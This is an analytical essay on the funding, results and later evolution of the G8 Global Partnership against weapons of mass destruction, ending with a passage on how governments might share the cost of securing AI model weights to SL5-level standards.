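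This is sensible advice, but it repeats much of what the leaders had written into their guidelines in 2002. The review also states that most projects were "well on track", but gives no figures for spending or completed work. A cable about the drafting, the US Embassy Berlin's *March 29 Meeting of the G-8 Global Partnership* (2007), helps explain why. The French delegate wanted to include figures, such as the number of submarines Russia had dismantled, but the Russian delegate opposed using any. Everyone agreed that figures caused controversy and delay. Germany had deliberately limited its draft to points on which the partners already agreed. The review is therefore poor evidence of how well the projects were going.

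The cable also records German and Japanese delegates saying that the spending was becoming hard to defend at home, a problem that better legal agreements would not solve. People who had heard of the Partnership at all thought of it as aid for a country now rich from oil.

### Paying through another donor

The review recommended that a country without its own agreement with Russia join a project led by a larger donor. Several governments were already doing this, which was called piggybacking, at Shchuch'ye, where Britain had an agreement with Russia and staff to supervise the work. The smaller donor signed an arrangement with Britain and sent the money, and Britain dealt with Russian permits, contractors and inspections.

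New Zealand, for example, gave Britain $1.2 million to refurbish an electrical substation that the plant needed. The sum was too small to justify negotiating a treaty with Russia. The builders finished on budget and slightly early, and Russia took over the substation in November 2006.

Belgium, the Czech Republic, Finland, Ireland, Norway and Sweden also contributed through Britain. Together with New Zealand's money, their contributions came to about $4.4 million. Canada's C$33 million for the railway and France's €6 million for equipment bring the total to roughly $43 million, less than a tenth of the €360 million Italy had promised to Pochep.

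Piggybacking, in which donors funded projects through another country's programme, was harder to use for larger sums. The lead donor needed enough staff to manage everyone's projects, and a government spending hundreds of millions would normally want to choose the contractors itself. Piggybacking also did not prevent Russian delays. If work stopped at Shchuch'ye, Britain and its partners all had to wait, even if the partners' accounts already showed the money as spent.

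### The pooled fund

The Northern Dimension fund, the shared clean-up fund at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, could handle larger amounts. Under MNEPR, donors who shared a fund could appoint a coordinator with the same rights as their own, including access and tax exemption. Donors no longer each had to negotiate separately for every project.

By 2008 Canada, the European Union and seven European governments had reported contributing about €100 million to the fund, more than three times the amount that had gone through Britain. Even Belgium, which gave €500,000, could take part in work too large for it to manage alone.

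The fund was slow to start, so Canada's contribution went unspent for at least two years. During the delay, the money donors had paid in stayed in a bank in London. Part of the delay was useful, because the managers had commissioned a plan for the whole region so that donors would not each clean up one corner of a base without knowing what the others were doing. France, which was already working at Gremikha, a former submarine base, credited the plan with improving coordination there.

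Canada probably made the best use of these alternatives. It kept spending through Britain and the fund while its diplomats negotiated an agreement with Russia, then used that agreement for the larger job of scrapping submarines.

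## Whether fulfilment means money spent or weapons secured

The United States had spent its money on the store at Mayak and the builders had completed it, but while it stood empty, the plutonium it was meant to hold was no safer than before.

"Keeping the promise" could mean that governments spent the sum they named, that they finished the projects, or that they made it harder to steal a weapon or the means to make one. The leaders' text supports the first, and narrowest, reading because they promised to raise money. But the spending was not an end in itself. Chuen (2004), in *The Global Partnership and Submarine Dismantlement*, argued that governments should measure success "not by funds transferred but by real achievements on the ground".

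The Partnership probably met its funding pledge, if allocations count as spending and Russia counts as a donor. In completed work, it did well on submarines, got about halfway on chemical weapons and barely started on plutonium. It is much harder to establish whether the danger fell.

### Results by 2010

Most of the figures below come from the G8 report for the 2011 summit at Deauville, France. The number of buildings comes from NTI and covers Russia and its neighbours.

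| Work | Result by 2010 |
|---|---|
| Chemical agent destroyed | 19,600 of 39,967 tonnes |
| Retired submarines dismantled, north-west Russia | 117 of 120 |
| Retired submarines dismantled, Russian Far East | 73 of 78 |
| Radioactive generators removed from lighthouses | 539 of roughly 700 to 1,000 |
| Buildings with weapons-usable nuclear material that received better security | 210 of about 250 |
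| Surplus Russian weapons plutonium disposed of | almost none of 34 tonnes |

The Partnership cannot take credit for all 190 submarines, because Russia and the United States had been scrapping them since the 1990s. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Russian Nuclear Submarines* (2004) that the Pentagon alone had paid to dismantle 27 missile submarines by March 2004.

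In 2008 the G8 published target dates for the work in Russia, against which progress can be checked. Russia was to dismantle all its retired submarines by 2010, but eight remained. The chemical weapons plant at Shchuch'ye was to be ready in 2008 and began work in March 2009. The plant at Pochep was due in 2009 and opened in November 2010. The plant at Kizner, also due in 2009, had not opened when the G8 reported in May 2011.

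These delays are modest for plants that handle nerve agent, but Russia also had a legal deadline. It missed the Chemical Weapons Convention's original deadline of 2007 and then an extended one of 2012. It had destroyed about 30% of its stock by 2009 and 85% by 2015, according to *Russia Destroys Last Chemical Weapons* (Sanders-Zakre, 2017). Russia destroyed the last of it on 27 September 2017, and the OPCW, which polices the Convention, confirmed that day that all 39,967 declared tonnes had been destroyed (OPCW, 2017). Russia was not unusually late, since the United States had the same original deadline and still had about a tenth of its own stock left.

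### Who paid for the results

Foreign partners helped dismantle only 21 of the 69 submarines that Russia scrapped between 2002 and mid-2007, according to the G8's 2007 report.

The money was divided quite differently. US Embassy Berlin's *February 27-28 Meeting of the G-8 Global Partnership Working Group in Berlin* (2007) records Oleg Rozhkov, the Russian delegate, saying that Russia had received $493 million for submarine work. His ministry put the figure at $443 million. Even the lower figure is more than the $348 million that Russia had spent on submarines by June 2007, according to the G8 Research Group. The donors apparently paid more and scrapped fewer boats. Much of their money went into work that a count of submarines leaves out, such as Germany's store for reactor compartments at Sayda Bay.

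Russia paid far more than the donors did for chemical disarmament. Rozhkov said Russia had received $300 million, and it had spent $1.67 billion of its own. By that count foreigners had paid about 15% of the total, though the donors put their contribution higher. Moscow had hoped for much more. After the summit Sergei Kiriyenko, who chaired the state commission for chemical disarmament, planned on foreigners paying a third and thought they might pay half, according to Interfax's *Foreign aid for disposal of Russian chemical weapons could reach 50%*. Later in the decade the plan was for 160.4 billion roubles from the Russian budget and 34.2 billion from abroad, or 18% of the total, according to Space War's *Chemical Weapon Disarmament Rows*.

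By March 2017 Russia had spent more than 330 billion roubles on destroying its chemical weapons, according to Interfax's *Russia spends over 330 bln rubles to scrap chemical weapons* (2017). Foreign aid had reached about 19.5 billion roubles by January 2009, so it is plausible but not certain that it later reached the planned 34.2 billion. If it did, it covered a little under a tenth of the total cost.

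The dollar figures for Russia's spending are misleadingly low. The Herald's *Russia reports destruction of all remaining chemical weapons* converts 290 billion roubles into "more than $5 billion", which is about right at the 2017 exchange rate. But Russia spent much of the money when the rouble was worth twice as much. At the rate Russia used for its chemical weapons spending in 2008, the same sum would be about $10 billion.

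The donors' tenth of the bill also understates what they did, because their help came early. Germany and four other donors helped build Gorny, the first plant to open, and Germany and five others helped at Kambarka, the second to finish destroying its stock. Germany did much of the design work for destruction plants and supplied equipment such as an incinerator, an evaporator and a system for draining munitions, according to SIPRI's *The forgotten science of cooperative threat reduction*. Russia paid for nearly everything at Maradykovsky and Leonidovka, with some Swiss help.

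The largest American contribution was at Shchuch'ye, where Congress had authorised more than $1 billion for a plant that would destroy about 14% of the stockpile, according to GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2006). So the donors can fairly say they helped Russia to start when it could not easily have started alone, although Russia paid for most of the rest.

### Whether the danger fell

Destroying chemical agent is the clearest case of reducing the danger, because destroyed weapons cannot be stolen. But the tonnage destroyed is a crude measure, because it does not show how attractive the weapons were to thieves. Gorny and Kambarka held older blister agents. Shchuch'ye held over 5,400 tonnes of nerve agent in several million ready-to-use shells and warheads, according to Green Cross International's *Green Cross Congratulates Russia on Historic Milestone* (2017). These included the shells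 that Lugar had worried would fit into a briefcase. Thieves would surely have preferred the weapons at Shchuch'ye, where destruction did not begin until almost seven years after the Kananaskis summit.

Workers in Russia drained the munitions and mixed the agent with hot water and caustic chemicals. This made the agent useless as a weapon but produced thousands of tonnes of toxic waste, which Russia still had to treat in 2017. The waste is a problem for people who live near the plants, but it is not a reason to doubt that the stockpile is gone.

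Security at nuclear sites is harder to judge. By early 2007 the US Department of Energy had helped improve security at 175 of the 210 buildings on its list, at a cost of $1.3 billion, according to GAO. The department and the Pentagon had also finished work at 62 of 97 planned warhead sites, for another $920 million. The improvements included modern fences, surveillance cameras and equipment for tracking nuclear material. This was probably the work most relevant to preventing nuclear terrorism, and the United States paid for most of it.

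But security upgrades only help if they are maintained, and in 2007 GAO doubted that the American agencies could tell whether Russia was maintaining the new equipment. The count of completed buildings was also less reliable than it appeared. GAO noted that the Department of Energy recorded a building as complete even where it might add more upgrades later. An American programme to move the material into fewer places, so that there would be fewer buildings to guard, had only limited success. GAO blamed no single cause but questioned Moscow's political commitment to the cooperation.

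Cooperation ended in late 2014 with some planned work unfinished. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* concludes that the American work improved security and that little is known about conditions since then. Destroying a shell is permanent, but a building can lose its guards without any outsider noticing.

The evidence is weakest for the weapons scientists. The G8 reported in 2007 that more than 17,000 of them had taken part in over 1,400 research projects since 2002. A separate British programme was on course to create about 3,000 jobs in former Soviet weapons centres by March 2012, though only around half were for weapons specialists. These figures show how many people received help, but not how many would otherwise have sold their knowledge, and it is difficult to see how anyone could find that out. Rozhkov told delegates in 2007 that the work with scientists was "done". By 2011 Russia had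 decided to leave the Moscow science centre that ran many of the projects.

### Russia's two priorities

Rozhkov's remark was part of a wider disagreement over priorities. Russia wanted the donors to concentrate on submarines and chemical weapons, but at the February 2007 meeting every other delegation supported a broader set of priorities. Rozhkov replied that the time was not right for "radical changes".

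The other governments had a good case. In its review that year, the G8 Global Partnership Working Group said the partners' work "has made the world safer" but conceded that they had not fully addressed plutonium or biological security. Russia's 34 tonnes of surplus plutonium were enough for about 8,500 warheads. A British delegate cited a report by Chatham House, a London research institute, that praised the Partnership but described it as weak on biological weapons. A German intelligence official told the same meeting that terrorists had no apparent nuclear capability but were getting better at chemical and biological weapons. This was an argument for doing more about biological weapons and for finishing the chemical work.

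Russia argued that the donors should finish what they had started. It had a treaty deadline to meet, had just promised another $4 billion of its own, and needed all the foreign money for chemical weapons to be spent by the end of 2009 to finish destroying them by 2012. In 2008 the G8 largely gave way and agreed to concentrate its work in Russia on Russia's two programmes.

This seems defensible for chemical weapons, because the deadline for destroying them was real, the shells were portable, and destruction was permanent. The case is much weaker for the submarines.

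### Were the submarines a security problem?

GAO reported in 2004 that the United States regarded Russia's general-purpose submarines as neither a military threat nor a proliferation threat. Even for missile submarines, the Pentagon planned to stop paying to cut up the bows and sterns, because those parts had no military value. Norway, one of the world's largest seafood exporters, was worried about its fishing industry. According to Chuen, Russia had until recently treated the old fleet as mainly an environmental problem.

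Defenders of dismantling the submarines pointed to their reactors. *An Overview of the Dismantlement of Nuclear Submarines*, a Canadian government video, describes two reactors in each boat, with fuel that was "bomb-grade material effectively". In 2004 about 60% of the retired submarines still had spent fuel aboard, and one had sunk in 2003 on its way to a shipyard. Scrapping the missile submarines also helped Russia meet its obligations under arms reduction treaties with the United States.

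Fuel is quite secure inside a submarine, which weakens the argument about fuel. Chuen points out that fuel assemblies are very difficult to remove from a reactor, so thieves would find it easier to steal fuel stored ashore, where it was much less secure. On this reasoning, donors should have protected the fuel already ashore before unloading any more, and boats in no danger of sinking could have waited. Instead, donors were mostly scrapping such boats. Bellona reported that Alan Heyes, a British official, gave a similar warning at a conference in 2005, saying that the Partnership must not become a "scrap metal project" that made matters worse by concentrating too much on dismantlement.

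The US Department of Energy told GAO that spent submarine fuel was a low priority compared with other radioactive sources, such as abandoned generators. Chuen disagreed about the fuel but was just as worried about the generators. Nearly 1,000 of them powered navigation beacons along Russia's coasts, and most were unprotected. Each contained enough strontium-90 for a powerful "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosive to scatter radioactive material.

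If so, the 539 generators may be better evidence of reduced danger than the 190 submarines, though the danger was a dirty bomb, not a nuclear explosion. Work on the old fuel ashore was slower. Britain wanted to secure about 22,000 fuel assemblies at Andreeva Bay, a former naval base near the Norwegian border. It had paid for shielding and other preparations, but in 2011 the partners did not expect to start removing the fuel until 2014, well after they expected the submarines to be dismantled.

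The submarine money was largely environmental aid, so counting all of it as protection against terrorists overstates what the Partnership did for security. Leaking reactors are still worth dealing with, and Norway and Japan had good reason to care about the sea.

### The compliance scores

The partners could not agree on how to measure spending either. In February 2007 Rozhkov wanted the review to show how low a percentage of their pledges the donors had spent. Andrew Semmel, the American delegate, objected that governments cannot spend money before their parliaments release it. He preferred to compare what a donor had spent or assigned with the funds available to it. This is a fair way to judge the officials who run a programme, but it does not test whether a donor has kept its pledge. A government could promise €1 billion, budget €10 million, spend all of it and score 100%.

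The G8 Research Group tried to provide an outside verdict by scoring each member on a scale from −1 to +1. The nine members averaged +0.22 for the 2007 commitment and +0.33 for 2008. Canada and Britain rose and France fell, so the net change was equivalent to one member moving up one step. The averages also give Japan's $200 million pledge the same weight as America's $10 billion. Weighted by pledge, both would be between about +0.7 and +0.8 at either 2002 or 2007 exchange rates.

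For 2008 the G8 Research Group published its rules:

- −1 for a member that provides no new funds and joins no new programmes;
- 0 for a member that pays substantially less than an even yearly pace requires, or that keeps paying but starts nothing new;
- +1 for a member that keeps paying in line with previous years and keeps supporting its existing programmes.

A government that pays steadily and starts nothing new qualifies for both a score of 0 and a score of +1. Because the test for +1 compares a donor with its own past, a government that has always paid very little can pass by continuing to do so.

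The scores are even harder to explain. In 2007 Italy had paid 3% of its pledge and scored 0, with credit for attending meetings in Murmansk and joining a separate scheme to expand nuclear power. Germany scored +1, and the assessment cited Lüdeking's figure of nearly half its pledge, although the Research Group's own table implied 28%. Russia scored +1 for spending on its own weapons, and the United States scored +1 "despite lower contributions" than in earlier years.

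In 2008 the European Union was ahead of the even pace but got 0 because it had no new projects. Canada and Germany were well behind that pace, but the Research Group called both "on track" and gave them +1. France got −1 for being behind and starting nothing new, though it should have got 0 under the published rules. Italy had paid a much smaller share of its pledge than France, but it kept its 0 partly because it had just announced a €71.5 million ship for carrying spent fuel.

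Some of this is carelessness in the 2008 assessment. It reports that Britain had spent "at least USD4.3 million" and was only very slightly behind schedule. Both cannot be true of a $750 million pledge, and the figure should presumably be about $430 million. The assessment also states that Italy should have spent €726 million by the end of 2008, but an even pace from June 2002 would have required about €650 million.

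More fundamentally, the scoring rules do not match the promise. In 2008 the leaders said they were determined "to accomplish priority projects", but a member could earn +1 without completing one. The Research Group had a reason to look at money, since results are hard to divide among donors. Fifteen donors, counting the European Union, helped pay for Shchuch'ye, and the destruction of a given shell there cannot sensibly be credited to any one of them. But the scores did not consistently correspond to the money either, so they are poor evidence that a government kept its promise in any of the three senses.

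## The 2011 extension beyond Russia

Before the June 2007 summit at Heiligendamm, in Germany, American officials lobbied the other G8 governments for another "10 plus 10 over 10" to begin in 2012, when the original pledge ended. The United States would again pledge $10 billion and the other seven members would together match it, according to World Politics Review's *Future Global Nonproliferation Partnership Would Need More Follow-Through*. The seven included Russia, so its spending on its own weapons would presumably have counted towards the matching half.

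The proposal failed. The leaders focused on climate change and other subjects, and their statement praised the Partnership but conceded that it needed to become more efficient. In the accompanying report, the G8 (2007) reaffirmed its 2002 commitment.

Germany, which chaired the G8 in 2007, openly expressed reluctance in May. According to the US Embassy Berlin cable *German Reaction USG Proposal to Expand and Extend the G-8 Global Partnership* (2007), Peter Ammon of the German foreign ministry saw little enthusiasm in his government for an extension while the partners still had so much of their first pledge to fulfil. Reading from notes, Ammon said that Japan had delivered 1.8% of its pledge, Canada and the United States about 20% each, and France nothing. These figures were too low (the United States had delivered 37%, according to the working group's tables), but his argument doesn't depend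 on them, because the seven large donors other than the United States and Russia had paid about a quarter of their pledges.

Ammon also gave Germany's own pledge as $1.5 billion. This suggests that the pledge was in dollars rather than euros, but the evidence is weak because the notes were wrong about several other countries.

In March 2007, the British, American and Canadian delegates to the working group asked why Germany's draft review did not mention the years after 2012. The German chair answered that it was difficult to commit leaders so far ahead. Berenice Gare, for Britain, pointed out that the leaders had made a ten-year commitment in 2002. The US Embassy Berlin cable on the meeting described most delegations' support for expansion as genuine but said it might not extend to the rest of their governments.

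### From Russia to the rest of the world

Governments agreed more easily on extending the Partnership to new countries than on providing new money. The 2002 statement had promised projects "initially in Russia", and Canada argued that the Partnership was always meant to be global. Italy's delegate complained that donors had turned down worthy proposals for other countries because they had concentrated on Russia in the early years.

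By the autumn of 2007, Canada, France, Britain, Italy, Japan, the European Commission and the United States all supported expansion, according to US Embassy Berlin's *October 30 G-8 Global Partnership Meeting Focuses on Geographic Expansion and Modalities* (2007). Russia agreed in principle, but its delegate, Oleg Rozhkov, wanted each new recipient to apply formally, as Ukraine had done. He doubted that donors had enough money and staff, and he resisted counting projects they were already running outside Russia and the former Soviet Union.

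That last objection mattered to how the money was counted, because the United States was already paying for threat reduction in other regions. If the Partnership included that work, its total would rise without any new spending. Rozhkov's concern about the accounting was reasonable, though he also had an obvious interest in keeping the donors' attention on Russia.

In July 2008, at Hokkaido in Japan, the G8 leaders agreed, against Russia's wishes, that the Partnership should run projects worldwide. They gave few details of how, as Arms Control Association's *G-8 Nonproliferation Effort to Shift Focus* noted at the time. Britain had drafted a model agreement that showed new recipients in advance what terms on tax and liability a donor would expect. This was probably the most useful preparation anyone made, because donors had spent years negotiating those terms with Moscow.

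The working group's annex for 2009 was the first to include projects outside the former Soviet Union. By 2011 at least twelve partners, counting the European Union, were working in regions including Central Asia, Southeast Asia, Africa, the Middle East and the Americas, according to the G8 (2011) report on the Partnership.

### Was there a second $20 billion?

At Muskoka, Canada, in June 2010, the leaders asked their experts for options on "programming and financing beyond 2012". So money was on the agenda. In May 2011, at Deauville in France, they extended the Partnership without setting an end date and gave it four themes:

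- nuclear and radiological security;
- biological security;
- engagement of scientists who have weapons expertise;
- help for countries carrying out UN Security Council Resolution 1540.

The G8 declaration (2011) contains no sum for the extension. The leaders wrote only that partners would decide funding "on a national, joint, or multilateral basis".

The Nuclear Threat Initiative nevertheless reports, on its page about the Partnership, that the G8 pledged at Deauville to collect $20 billion over the next decade. It lists $10 billion from the United States, $2 billion from Russia, $7.5 billion from the other G8 states and the "remaining" $1.42 billion from the European Union and other countries. If this were right, the 2011 extension would have renewed the Kananaskis pledge in full.

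The new promise described on the page is almost certainly a mistake. The four amounts add up to $20.9 billion, so the last one cannot be what remained of $20 billion. The American and Russian amounts are the same as in 2002, and the European Union's original pledge of €1 billion was worth about $1.42 billion at the exchange rate of late May 2011. The purposes listed, former Soviet weapons and Russia's old submarines, are also those of 2002 and do not match the four themes the leaders had just adopted. Somebody seems to have converted a list of the old pledges at that week's exchange rate and mistaken it for a new promise.

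President Barack Obama called for a ten-year extension at the Nuclear Security Summit in Washington in April 2010 and committed "up to another $10 billion", according to *The Future Role of the G-8 Global Partnership* (Jenkins 2010). Bonnie Jenkins coordinated threat reduction at the State Department, so this is good evidence of what the United States offered. No other government appears to have offered a matching sum, and the leaders did not mention the American offer at Deauville.

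It is also unclear how much the offer was worth. Jenkins put American spending at $1 billion a year in Russia and the former Soviet Union and $450 million a year elsewhere, which would come to $14.5 billion over ten years. If the $10 billion ceiling covered all of this work, it would have allowed a cut of almost a third. But Jenkins described the money as being for new projects, which suggests that it would add to existing work and so be a very large increase. In either case, the United States offered "up to" $10 billion, which did not commit it to a minimum.

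The Deauville declaration doesn't explain why the other governments offered no sum, but 2011 was a bad year to ask for money. In the same document, European governments promised to keep cutting their deficits and the United States promised a plan to cut its own. Japan was paying to rebuild after the earthquake and tsunami that March. Germany's objection from 2007 also still applied, since several donors were well short of their first pledges.

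### Resolution 1540 and cheaper work

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, requires every state to pass and enforce laws that keep weapons of mass destruction, and the materials for them, away from terrorists and other private groups. That means criminal laws, export licences, border checks and rules for laboratories and nuclear sites. Many governments lack the lawyers, inspectors and equipment to do this, and they can ask for help through a committee of the Security Council. By 2011 some G8 members had responded to 37 such requests.

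The resolution gave the Partnership a reason to work in countries that had never possessed nuclear or chemical weapons. In 2008, outside experts had told the Arms Control Association that work in new countries would probably focus less on securing materials and more on laws and oversight. Helping a ministry draft an export law costs far less than dismantling a submarine, at $7 million each, so a fall in spending after 2012 would not prove that donors were making less effort.

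In its report for 2013, the Foreign & Commonwealth Office argued that a system built only to detect biological attacks would decay from lack of use. It preferred to improve ordinary disease surveillance, which health services need anyway and which would also detect an attack. This seems right as policy, but it makes threat reduction hard to separate from health aid, and a donor can fairly report the same laboratory as either.

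### Matching requests to donors

Since Deauville, no member has owed the Partnership a set amount. Countries and international organisations propose projects, and each donor chooses which to support. The country holding the G8 presidency (the G7 presidency since 2014) chairs the Partnership for a year and sets its priorities. The working group now meets twice a year and has four expert sub-groups, according to the Global Partnership's *How We Work*. Members share sensitive information through a secure website.

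Britain organised the first of these "matchmaking" sessions in June 2013. Participants submitted more than 100 proposals on nuclear and radiological security. By October, donors were discussing about 15% of them and five were close to starting. The chemical security group received 22 proposals and reported that two had been carried out: a safety programme in Kenya and a training programme run by Interpol. Biological security did better, with well over $40 million of new funding during the year.

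The hundred proposals had led to five projects after only four months. That is a small share, but Italy had needed 32 months to get from its submarine agreement to its first contract, and some of the proposals presumably did not deserve money. The more serious weakness is that no donor has to take up a good proposal, so all of them can pass it over. This was also true in 2002, but donors then had pledges to spend.

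Donors also need to know what to pay for. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries draw up plans for improving their nuclear security. These plans would be a very good guide for donors, but the agency may share them only with the permission of the country concerned. In 2013 British officials wrote to countries with nuclear programmes to ask for that permission, and by October the agency had begun to hold regional meetings where countries with plans could meet possible donors.

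Some money goes directly through the agency. In the White House's *2012 Nuclear Security Summit Deliverable* (2012), the partners reported giving more than $55 million to the agency's Nuclear Security Fund since 2010. This is closer to sharing costs than matching donors with projects is, although every contribution is still voluntary.

The Partnership had 24 members in March 2012, including Kazakhstan, and 27 by the end of 2013, after Mexico, the Philippines and Hungary joined. Chile, Georgia, Jordan, Portugal and Spain have joined since. The British report described a move away from a club of donors and recipients, and Ukraine's changing role gives this some support. Ukraine was the only "recipient only" member in 2010, and in 2013 it was co-chairing the chemical security group with Poland.

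More members did not necessarily mean more countries paying. In 2020, when the United States held the chair, US Assistant Secretary of State Ford told the members that the task was too large for "a mere handful of countries". The speech, *The Global Partnership: Still Standing Strong Against WMD Proliferation* (Ford, 2020), is mostly thanks and encouragement, but it also asks for better matchmaking, smaller sums and contributions in kind. These requests suggest that the members were not yet sharing the work widely.

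### Russia leaves

Russia withdrew from the joint work in stages. It decided to leave the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow while the Partnership was still planning its second decade. By then, that centre and its counterpart in Kyiv had supported about 4,000 research projects. The other funders continued working with the remaining members, and the centre was still attending the Partnership's meetings in February 2026, according to ISTC (2026).

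The 1992 "umbrella agreement", which gave the Pentagon its legal basis for working in Russia, expired in June 2013 after Russia refused to renew it on the old terms. The two governments replaced it with a narrower arrangement under MNEPR, the nuclear clean-up treaty of 2003. Work on nuclear security could continue, but the Pentagon stopped helping Russia to destroy missiles and chemical weapons. Most of the remaining nuclear security work ended late in 2014.

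Russia nevertheless remained a member of the Partnership. When the British minister Hugh Robertson handed over the chair in December 2013, he wished Russia success with its 2014 presidency.

Russia annexed Crimea three months later. On 24 March 2014 the leaders of the other seven G8 countries met in The Hague and suspended their participation in the group until Russia changed course. In effect this shut Russia out, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative calls it an expulsion. In June the seven met in Brussels instead of going to the summit that Russia had planned at Sochi. The Partnership carried on under the G7. When members of the Global Partnership declared their support for Ukraine in March 2022, Russia was not among the 31 members listed beneath the statement.

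Russia supplied over a quarter of the first decade's funding, according to projected figures, all of it for its own weapons. When Russia left, the partnership lost both its largest recipient and its second-largest contributor, so later totals can be compared only with the first decade's total excluding Russia's contribution.

### The work up to 2026

Biological security became a higher priority from 2014, according to Chatham House's *Evaluation of the Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials*. Since 2021 the members have added work on biological risks in Africa, renewed efforts to reduce the use of highly enriched uranium, support for Ukraine, and a programme against disinformation about weapons of mass destruction.

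Ukraine is now a priority for nuclear security. Davenport (2026), in *France Announces Priorities for Global Partnership*, reports that members paid in 2025 to protect the country's nuclear facilities and to train police to counter nuclear smuggling. Of that year's 344 projects, nearly half concerned nuclear and radiological security, more than 100 biological threats, and 56 chemical security. Twenty years earlier, the Partnership was paying for equipment to destroy Russia's nerve agent. The chemical projects in 2025 included help for inspectors looking for undeclared weapons in Syria and work on the threat from Russia's use of toxic chemicals against Ukraine.

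Canada, which held the chair in 2025, set up a coordination unit to support continuity from one presidency to the next. Its closing message also describes a new strategy on technologies that could help people make or detect weapons of mass destruction, including artificial intelligence, drones and gene editing. Canada had worked on preparations for the strategy at a workshop in Britain that June, which Wilton Park's *The Good, the Bad, and the Actionable* (2025) summarises. France took over in January 2026 and said it would concentrate on governance, new members and making the Partnership better known.

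The members also commissioned the first independent evaluation of the Partnership, which Chatham House finished in February 2026. According to the Global Partnership's summary, the evaluators concluded that the Partnership had been decisive in reducing the risks it was set up to address and that its absence would leave a dangerous gap. They also found that some members barely took part or did not attend meetings, that funding and leadership were concentrated in a few countries, and that the members no longer shared one compelling problem, as they had in 2002. Canada and Britain, both members, paid for the study, and the evaluators looked closely at only 13 projects or groups of projects out of thousands. The criticisms are probably more reliable than the praise, because the sponsors had no reason to want them.

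### Did dropping the target reduce the money?

The table shows the total value of the projects that members reported for each year from 2018, as listed in the Global Partnership's *GP Annex*.

| Year | Members with reported projects | Projects | Value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 18 | 295 | 1,100 |
| 2019 | not stated | 182 | 534 |
| 2020 | 14 | 245 | 669 |
| 2021 | 10 | 181 | 477 |
| 2022 | 17 | 282 | 2,100 |
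| 2023 | 25 | 319 | 2,000 |
| 2024 | 18 | 424 | 1,920 |
| 2025 | 15 | 344 | 3,130 |

These values average about $1.5 billion a year. In the first decade, donors other than Russia together probably paid between $1.4 billion and $1.5 billion a year. At first sight, then, funding did not fall without a target, and in 2025 it was far above the earlier rate.

The later record looks worse after adjusting for inflation and geographic coverage. Prices rose by roughly a third between the middle of the first period and the middle of the second, so each dollar bought less. The later totals also cover the whole world, whereas the working group left out projects beyond the former Soviet Union until 2009. The United States alone was spending $450 million a year on such projects by 2010. Including them in the first decade's total would raise its average above the later one, even before adjusting for inflation.

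The later totals may be too incomplete to show a fall. In 2021 the ten members that reported put their projects at $477 million, about a third of what Jenkins said the United States alone was spending in 2010. American spending on threat reduction could in theory have shrunk that much, but a year later seven more members reported and the total more than quadrupled. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine must explain part of the jump, and the reports missing in 2021 probably explain much of the rest. The Partnership has also posted two versions of its annex for 2024, one of them labelled as including Germany and the European Union, so even a large donor's figures can arrive late.

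The totals could also be too high. They give the value of projects, which may differ from the money paid that year. If members list a three-year project at its full value every year, adding up the years counts it three times. Fewer members reported in 2025 than in 2018, yet the total was almost three times as large. A few big programmes evidently determine the total, which fits the evaluators' finding that funding is concentrated.

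Even with perfect figures, it would be hard to attribute a fall in spending to the lack of a target. The target disappeared just as the expensive submarine and chemical weapons projects in Russia were ending, public budgets were tight and relations with Moscow were getting worse. Each of these could have reduced spending even if governments had kept making pledges in the same way. The old target had also done little to raise the American contribution. It probably did more to raise that of a newcomer such as Canada, which then had a public figure to meet, a kind of pressure that no government joining since 2011 has faced.

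The evidence does not show that dropping the target lowered contributions, though it may have lowered those of the smaller donors. It did make contributions much harder to judge. When a German official complained in 2007 about how little of its pledge Japan had paid, anyone with the working group's tables could check the complaint and correct it. For 2025, sixteen of the 31 members reported no projects. Some of them may have helped in ways that cost little, which the Partnership says it values, and others may not have sent in their figures. None of them had promised a sum, so their contributions cannot be checked against a pledge.

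## What governments could expect if they shared the cost of securing AI model weights

A trained AI model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how it responds. Anyone who copies the file can run the model. Weight security means protecting the file against theft and unauthorised copying. As with plutonium, people far from the owner can suffer if that protection fails.

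A developer that sells access to its model over the internet can refuse dangerous requests and cut off customers who abuse it, but it has no such control over a thief with a copy. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, contrasts theft with manipulating a model through prompts, which may cause unsafe behaviour for a while but doesn't create "a fully unconstrained copy of the model". Criminals could use such a copy to attack hospitals or banks in any country, and a government could use one to save years of research. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), theft would also make international coordination harder. If two governments agree to hold back a dangerous model and somebody steals it, they still face the danger despite having given up the benefits of using it.

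The developer bears only part of this harm. An essay from the Institute for Progress (IFP) gives the example of a foreign government that hides a flaw in a model so it can exploit that flaw in a future war. The flaw does not reduce the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little reason to look for it. A company that weighs only its own losses will buy too little protection, much as each ally in Olson and Zeckhauser's model bought too little defence.

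### What strong protection involves

Researchers usually grade the security of model weights on a five-level scale that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues introduced in a 2024 report for the research institute RAND. Security Level 5 (SL5) should stop the most capable governments from stealing a model's weights, even when they make that model their top priority.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft standard would put every computer that handles the weights inside a "weight enclave", on a network with no outside connection. Only software that staff had tested and signed could run there. The weights would be decrypted only inside the chips. Staff would undergo one of five levels of vetting, and critical operations would need approval from two people.

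The draft also sets a physical limit on how fast data can leave the enclave. Copying one terabyte of weights over a line that carries one megabit per second would take about 93 days of continuous use, which would give the owner a good chance of noticing. The limit still works if an attacker has beaten the other defences. But it also forces the owner to move larger amounts of data on encrypted disks, which may rule out training one model at several sites.

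Much of this takes years to arrange. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and they warn that nobody can add the slowest parts, such as secure buildings and new chip features, at short notice. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory protection depends on a separate processor. Commercial chip makers also don't plan for physical attacks.

IFP estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities in the United States would need "tens of billions" in funding, so one country could easily spend as much as the G8 pledged at Kananaskis. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a smaller option, SL5 data centres that would only run trained models, and concludes that proven technology is enough to build them today. Their connections would be limited and their software fixed, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response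 and pilot projects.

### Who would pay under the proposed agreements

The international agreements proposed in 2025 and 2026 are mostly about what developers may train, and weight security comes in as a supporting condition.

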